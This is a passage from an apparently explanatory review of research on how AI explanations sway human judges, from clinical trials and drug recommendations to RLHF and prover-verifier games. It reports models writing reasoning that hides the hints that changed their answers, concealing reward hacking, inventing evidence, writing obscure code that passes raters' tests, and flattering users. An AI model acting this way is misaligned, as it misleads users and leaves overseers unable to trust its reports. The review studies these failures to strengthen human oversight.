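The physicians had practised for six years on average. They also saw 12 photographs, but typed up to three diagnoses of their own instead of choosing between two. The photographs showed skin conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease, from a set of 34. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

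Without help, the physicians ranked the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with a written explanation. This order is nearly the reverse of the lay results, and Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. However, the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not significant.

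When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever kind of output they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and attribute it to expertise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that, because physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could hardly become less accurate. In an open task, people can also adopt the AI's error without becoming less accurate. For example, a physician who switched from a wrong diagnosis of psoriasis to the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease would score zero both times. In the lay experiment, by contrast, any switch to a wrong prediction lowered accuracy.

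The physicians also ignored much of the AI's good advice. With its help, they put the right condition first in about 33% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%, although the AI was right in about 79%. They may therefore have resisted some wrong suggestions because they were generally reluctant to put the AI's answer first, rather than because they recognized the errors.

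The written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to which diagnoses to check. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49.

### Medical students on the physicians' task

To separate expertise from task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on cases the AI also got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

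This is a better comparison because both groups saw the same kind of case, but the label does not measure deference well here. A person who ignored the AI would still be labeled deferential after misdiagnosing the two or three cases that it got wrong. If physicians were right 11.5% of the time on those cases, about three-quarters of those who ignored the AI would get the label. A lay person who ignored the AI and chose between two options with 70% accuracy would get it only about 9% of the time.

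So on the open task, the label partly measures how well people can diagnose skin conditions by themselves. A smaller share of physicians than students would probably be labelled deferential even if both groups gave the AI's advice the same weight. The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians did worse before they saw the AI's advice. The finding is more informative among lay people. Deferential participants were 65.8% accurate before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others, so the people with the most to gain from the AI were also more likely to follow its errors.

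### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, people in half of the conditions gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. People in the other half saw the output straight away, then were asked to reconsider after it was hidden, so that everyone made two decisions.

Seeing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference was half a point for lay people (p = 0.650) and two points for physicians (p = 0.572). Seeing the answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, but this increase was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those with written explanations.

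Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI describes the order effect as a weak point in the physicians' firewall. The advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but the evidence for it is thin. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point increase represents about four people. The problem with the deferential label applies here too.

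An overseer who answers before seeing the AI's answer can at least compare the two. The benefit is less clear for non-experts, because their own answer may be little more than a guess.

### Explained and unexplained drug recommendations

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students had to choose the right drug from five options in questions from a bank used for teaching and medical exams, although the paper refers to physicians and diagnoses. Alone, they got 61.7% of such questions right, while GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that advised them, got 73.4%.

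For each of 15 questions, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4o's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded them for stating their real beliefs. The table shows the average probability they assigned to the correct drug in the second round.

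| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

The last two rows contain only cases in which the student and the AI disagreed. The explanation moved students towards the AI by about 14 points both when the AI was right and when the student was, so it did not help them work out which to believe.

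Because the AI was right on most questions, explanations still raised the average by 3.3 points. They would have lowered it only if the AI had been wrong more than 56% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues also estimate how much students trusted the AI from how far they changed their minds. If a wrong AI is equally likely to choose any of the other four drugs, a student who updates perfectly and believes that the AI has accuracy μ should satisfy

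μ / (1 − μ) = ¼ × (odds after the advice) / (odds before it)

where the odds are for the drug that the AI recommended. A student who moves from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 77% accurate (the paper gives 85% for this example, which does not follow from its formula).

By this measure, when students saw no explanations, they weighed correct recommendations as if the AI were 83.9% accurate and wrong ones as if it were 75.8% accurate. With explanations, these figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. Students gave the AI too much weight even without explanations, and explanations increased that weight by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

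The paper nevertheless concludes that explanations impaired students' discernment, because they made students revise their beliefs more when the advice was wrong. This larger revision doesn't establish that students became worse at telling good advice from bad. Students who already agree with a correct recommendation have little to revise, and wrong recommendations leave more room for a change of mind.

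### Probabilities beside the explanation

In the same experiment, half of the students saw a single recommendation, while the others saw the AI's two most likely drugs with a probability for each. In one question about a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack, GPT-4o gave 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its explanation described atorvastatin as a first-line treatment for cholesterol in high-risk patients, and fenofibrate as effective against the man's very high triglycerides, another type of blood fat, but less effective at lowering cholesterol.

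When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the probability that students gave to the correct drug by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities from the AI, and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations make people falsely certain when the AI has honestly expressed doubt. But the 3.5-point difference between the two drops is about as large as its standard error, so the experiment does not establish that explanations were more harmful when students saw probabilities.

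Students who saw probabilities also did better when the AI was wrong. Without an explanation, they named the correct drug 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for students who saw no probabilities. With an explanation, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. The explanation seems to have offset part of the benefit of the probabilities. When the AI was right, students who saw probabilities did three or four percentage points worse than those who didn't.

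Khanna and colleagues calculate that hospitals would do better to show explanations only when the AI is very confident, or only to less competent users. They derived these policies from the results and did not test them on anyone.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

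### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely, maybe or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Participants judged 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each set came from a different AI, although the same model made all the suggestions. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they included the hedges that radiologists use.

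Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than people with only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Those with only a written explanation agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Participants still ranked the AI with written explanations first on average and the one with heat maps last. They judged the heat-map AI to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

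Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, whether or not the AI's suggestion was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested collapsed lung tissue, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly led participants to agree with it. As with the asymmetrical mole, an explanation can be mostly true and still support the wrong diagnosis.

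When right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations, text combined with a heat map worked best, raising accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation and by 7.1 points compared with text alone. A heat map may let a trained reader check whether the AI used the part of the lung that the text describes. Readers spent about 43 seconds per image with both text and heat map, instead of 36.

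This benefit depends on bad suggestions coming with visibly bad explanations, and an overseer does not know whether that holds in a given case. When the explanation's quality did not match the suggestion's correctness, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, and the combination lowered it by 3.9 (p = 0.06).

### Specialists in their own field

None of these participants had fully specialized in the task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with its predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013).

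The gain was uneven, since 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Balanced accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the gain could have come just from agreeing more often with a more accurate AI. Still, the result suggests that explanations can help specialists, whereas the physicians in the skin-condition experiment tended to do better without them.

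### The same birds for experts and non-experts

Bird identification makes it easier to compare experts and non-experts on the same task. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested participants on six species, three easy and three hard, and used the results to class them as experts or non-experts. This avoids relying on participants' own ratings of their skill, though a test of six species is short.

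Each participant then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and written explanation. The prediction and explanation were both right for three birds, only the prediction was right for three, only the explanation was right for three, and both were wrong for three. The wording ranged from confident ("definitely", "clearly") to tentative ("might be", "appears to be").

An explanation counted as correct if it matched the predicted species, even if the photograph showed a different one. In one example, the AI wrongly predicted an American goldfinch but correctly described that species as a small yellow bird with black and white wings. In another, it correctly predicted a cerulean warbler but described the species incorrectly.

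Anyone can check a description against a photograph to see whether the bird is yellow, but knowing whether a cerulean warbler has a grey head takes an expert or a field guide. A non-expert who sees that the description does not match the photograph may reject a correct prediction because of its bad explanation. Even if the description matches, the non-expert cannot tell whether another yellow species would fit as well.

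Morrison and colleagues found that faulty explanations and participants' expertise both affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. The researchers chose photographs so that half of the model's predictions were wrong, whereas it had been right on about 86% of the larger set they chose from. Participants may therefore have been warier than they would be in ordinary use.

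### Decisions at work

Outside medicine, experience has not consistently protected people from an AI's errors. In a hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, accounting for participants' experience did not change the result, though people can choose applicants for years without learning which choices were good.

Lane and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 submissions. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper differ on whether an AI's narrative explanations improved those decisions, so the experiment is not yet firm evidence for or against the explanations.

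People at work may also have reasons not to look at an explanation. In a study of loan decisions, Chan (2026) found that people avoided explanations that cost them money. If the person responsible for a bad decision avoids the explanation that exposes it, the explanation doesn't help, even if that person is an expert.

### What expertise seems to supply

According to Columbia DBMI, the skin study's lead author, Orson Xu, thinks that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation can become part of the evidence. The mole and goldfinch examples fit this account. In both cases, the reader needed to know that other conditions or species share the same features, but the explanation did not include this.

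But starting with the right answer is not enough. The medical students who had chosen the correct drug gave it only 21.3% after a wrong recommendation with an explanation. Khanna and colleagues found that competent students who were unsure of themselves did 12.4 points worse with explanations when the AI was wrong, while overconfident, less competent students benefited most overall. An overseer needs enough confidence in a correct judgement to keep it after reading a fluent argument against it, but people who are equally confident in their wrong judgements will reject good advice.

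Competent people also have more correct answers to lose, which makes comparisons between groups misleading. The primary care physicians seemed resistant to the AI's errors partly because they were seldom right at the start. The competent students were often right at the start, which partly explains why they seemed vulnerable. The studies could have mostly avoided this problem by reporting how often people adopted the AI's wrong answer instead of how often they ended with the right one.

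In the skin study, lay people and physicians also read different explanations. The researchers told GPT-4V to write for a lay person in one experiment and for a medical reader with basic knowledge of dermatology in the other. They recruited the lay people mainly through an online platform for paid studies and the physicians through clinical networks, so the groups may have differed in motivation as well as knowledge. A cleaner test would give both groups the same cases and explanations, and ask everyone to accept or reject the AI's answer. Comparing d′ and the cut-off for each group would show whether specialists are better at recognizing the AI's errors or just less willing to agree with it.

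## Explanations that convince but are wrong

The written explanation of the atypical mole described the photograph fairly well but supported the wrong diagnosis. An explanation for a wrong answer can mislead in several ways, which require different remedies.

Some explanations are mistaken but not deceptive. For example, the highlighting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues included a faulty multiplication that anyone could find by redoing the calculation.

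Some explanations are unfaithful because they leave out what produced the answer. Suppose a user adds "I think it's C, but I'm not sure" to a physics question. The model switches its answer from B to C and writes a derivation of C that never mentions the suggestion. The user now seems to have independent confirmation, but the model may only have repeated the user's guess.

Training can also shape an explanation to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that wrongly answered that open-access journals would bring publishers more money. Before training, it argued nonsensically that publishers who stopped charging readers could spend the subscription income they had given up. After training, it supported the same wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the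 UK economy. The figures were about national economies, not publishers' income, but a rater accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

### Reasoning that leaves out what produced the answer

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated unfaithful reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models prompts with added features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

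In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to models trained to write long reasoning traces. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful trace should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones.

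Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning traces only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

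These rates are higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but it is hard to say how much models have improved, because the rates depend on how cases are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggestion, some of these methods agreed only slightly more often than chance.

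In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are summaries and leave out much of the trace. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

A reasoning trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. A hint might make a model reconsider the suggested answer and find good reasons for it, and those reasons might then decide its choice.

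However, the influence of a hint seems to be detectable before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use the hint, and their predictions were as accurate as those of another model that had read the whole reasoning trace.

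### Why faithfulness and checkability can come apart

A faithful trace can fail to reveal an error because the reader and the model lack the same knowledge. If a model has learned a false claim about a drug and relies on it, a faithful trace will state that claim, and a reader who doesn't know the drug will have no reason to object. If the model's reasoning leaves out an important exception, the trace will leave it out too.

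Even when a trace discloses a hint, the reader does not learn whether the hint was right. The disclosure is a reason for caution, but caution will help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones only if hinted answers are wrong more often than the model's other answers, or if the reader checks them.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the reader can check it. A model might guess the answer to a mathematics problem and then write a valid proof. The proof would not show how the model found the answer, but it would show that the answer was right. If the guess was wrong, any proof the model writes must contain a gap or a false step that a capable reader could find. Readers can't check explanations of diagnoses or news stories in this way, because the conclusion can be false even when every sentence supporting it is true.

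*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) treats explaining a model's reasoning and making its output legible as separate goals. A solution is legible in the paper's sense if a reader can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model reached it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow a reasoning trace and whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. Leading models scored highly on both, but a clear and complete argument for a wrong answer could also score highly. The paper presents these ratings as a complement to tests with models that deliberately evade oversight.

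### How rewarding approval can favour convincing errors

Developers call training on raters' verdicts reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can make wrong answers more convincing in the following way.

1. People judge a sample of a model's answers, usually with limited time. They miss some errors.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It learns to give high scores to the kinds of errors that people tend to miss.
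3. The original model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. Errors that people notice become rarer, while errors that look right become more common. If the answer comes with an argument, the argument changes in the same way.

Nobody has to intend this, and the model doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone.

Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

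new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose raters accept 20% of answers with an obvious mistake and 70% of answers with a subtle one, and the reward equals the acceptance rate. Before training, the model makes each kind of mistake half the time on a problem it cannot solve, so raters accept 45% of its answers. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a subtle mistake by e², or about 7.4. The model then makes subtle mistakes 88% of the time, and raters accept 64% of its answers, although all are still wrong.

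On problems the model can sometimes solve, training also favours right answers if raters accept them more often than subtle errors. The more easily raters can tell the two apart, the stronger this incentive is. If raters cannot check anything, a right answer and a convincing wrong one earn the same reward.

A related problem is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically connects biases in people's preferences to a tilted reward, and then to a change in the model's behaviour. A well-known case followed an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model told a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

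*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### An experiment on training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at catching errors. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short Python program to solve a problem.

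The researchers trained the story model separately with each of two reward models. One predicted how people had judged arguments about such stories. The other predicted which responses users preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' outputs. For programming, people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

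They then hired people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 raters for the stories were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage, but most people would need well over ten minutes to read its 5,000 or so tokens. The programming raters were ten students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

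| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

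After the models were trained, raters approved more of their answers in all three cases, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The first two rows of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

The raters became readier to accept answers and also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If about half of the story answers were wrong, we can use the share of mistaken verdicts to calculate how much more often raters accepted right answers than wrong ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, that gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to 4. With the other reward, it went from 14 points to −17, so raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

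Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the model was trained. Reduced effort does not seem to be the cause. The story raters used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The untrained story model often made obvious errors, such as starting to defend one answer and ending up defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently, and it quoted selectively from the story or invented evidence. On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organized, so raters could easily find the mistake.

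When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

### Problems with the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment and found a serious flaw in the reward that the original paper does not mention. The story reward models were never given the stories. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could score the argument only on whether it sounded right.

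The model being trained saw very little of the stories either, because the code cut them off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could not learn to answer correctly, so it could increase its reward only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

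They then fixed these problems for the Chatbot Arena reward, gave both models the full story and switched to a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. Chandna and colleagues suspect the length limit encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read.

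Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because people who judge long texts often lack the time to read them in full. That is true of many raters, but a rater who skims a story still has more information about it than a reward model that was never given it. The paper also presents its training as standard, which makes the omission important.

The criticism by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. They did not repeat the study with human raters, so they have not shown that the effect on people wasn't real. Even in their corrected version, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody has tested whether those answers became more convincing. They also do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

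The original experiment and the correction suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on what the judge can check. Training rewarded persuasive arguments when the judge lacked the story, but was associated with a large gain in accuracy when the judge had it. The base model may also have mattered, because accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but removed the full stories again.

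One possible remedy is to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### Explanations written to support a false label

Someone can also ask a model for a misleading explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw an explanation.

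GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing the phrase "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One false headline said Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 wrote that the organization would launch a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Even if the tour were real, it would not confirm the headline, but the details make the claim sound researched.

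| Effect on belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Most of the misleading effect came from the verdict itself, and the explanation increased that effect by a little over 40% in both cases. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less misled.

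Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. This conclusion is less secure, because people who already agree with an honest explanation have little to revise, like the medical students who agreed with correct drug recommendations. Comparing deceptive explanations with wrong verdicts given without an explanation avoids this problem.

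The researchers kept only the explanations that scored best for relevance and lack of repetition, so the results show the effect of carefully selected text. An earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also included trivia. One of its printed examples treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although black boxes are orange.

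### Training a model for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use training to make solutions easier to check. They first trained a large model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. It became good at solving them, but its solutions grew longer, tried several methods in a row and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, 2024).

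The alternative is a game, played in rounds, between a large model called the prover and a much smaller one called the verifier. The prover's initial training used roughly 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
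3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round, so that a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

Ideally, the helpful prover is always correct, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions and rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, though real models only approach this.

One problem was to find the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a reader has to check it against the question to find the mistake.

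### What happened to human accuracy

The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and excluded four who did no better than chance. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those from the model before training, although the trained model solved many more problems.

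Making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check, which is encouraging because the training used no human judgements of clarity. However, Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, not separate acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions, so some of the improvement could come from a change in how readily people accepted any solution.

In an earlier pilot with ten people, the sneaky solutions seemed to become harder to catch over the rounds. The evidence is weak because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

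The prover also became less capable than a model trained only for correctness, achieving about half of that model's improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

The method also depends on the verifier's size. With a much smaller verifier, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with repetitive phrases about "useful concepts". With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting tricks.

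More fundamentally, the researchers need to know the right answers during training. Without those answers, they could reward the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is close to ordinary RLHF. When they tried this, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, though that result comes from the same flawed pilot. Using the method in areas where nobody can supply the answers would depend on habits of clear explanation carrying over from areas where somebody can.

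The human test also did not closely match the situation of a real non-expert. Most adults can solve school mathematics problems if they have enough time, and the 45-second limit only made checking difficult. Someone judging university physics might not know whether the first equation in an equally clear solution was appropriate.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and a second turn its working into a clear proof. This could avoid the loss of accuracy. It would also avoid pressure on the solver's own reasoning, which they feared might teach a model to hide its intentions.

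Kim and Lee built such a system with small models. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions 56.9%. A version of the original method with the same models reached only 22.3%.

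Kim and Lee call the translator faithful, meaning only that it keeps the solver's answer. The text may not reflect how the solver found that answer. This is acceptable if the reader can check the text, but the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and on those the translator has to present a wrong answer.

The reward gives the translator little reason to make those errors visible. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses some reward if the verifier finds its translation more convincing than average. But it gets a fixed penalty if the translation is less convincing than average, and with the paper's settings that penalty is always larger. The translator therefore gets the most reward when its translation is slightly more convincing than average.

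Kim and Lee observed that the text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could judge the translations more accurately. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, a more structured format sometimes made errors harder to find.

Other recent work, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), trains models to write reasoning that another model can monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* compares three training methods on Qwen and Mistral models, with three other language models as monitors. Kirchner and colleagues found that training for a small verifier also helped people, but their result was for school mathematics, and it is uncertain whether reasoning that suits these much larger monitors would help a non-expert.

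## Critiques and debates as an aid to human judges

A justification gives the reader only the case for an answer. Researchers have tried to supply the case against it by asking a model to find fault with the answer, or by having two models argue for opposite answers. If the opposing text points to a specific mistake, the reader only has to check that point, which is usually easier than searching the whole answer. A debate also gives each side a reason to expose the other's errors, unlike the exam experiment, in which one model wrote the arguments for and against.

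### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticize summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game, which a reader could confirm by finding the name "Minecraft" in the story.

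In the main experiment, raters saw a long text and a summary of some aspect of it, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others could adopt or edit up to eight critiques from the model. Those with the model's help reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to make hard to detect. Raters found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of all the flaws that raters reported alone to be valid, and 71% of those reported with help. Assisted raters reported more flaws, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

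This is good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but it doesn't establish that people became better at telling good summaries from bad ones. The model produced critiques even for summaries with nothing wrong. When raters judged the model's own summaries, those with help criticized 78% of them, compared with 54% for those without, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Some of those summaries did have flaws that unassisted raters had missed, but a general shift towards rejection would also have lowered the ratings.

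### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to comment on computer programs. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a similarly named folder would also pass. A reader can confirm this by trying "/safedir2".

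The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, then measured how many of them CriticGPT caught. It caught substantially more than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time.

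CriticGPT also invented bugs, much more often than the contractors did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but included more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than critiques contractors wrote without help. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by removing invented or trivial problems, which could be difficult for a non-expert because dismissing an invented bug requires knowing that the code is fine.

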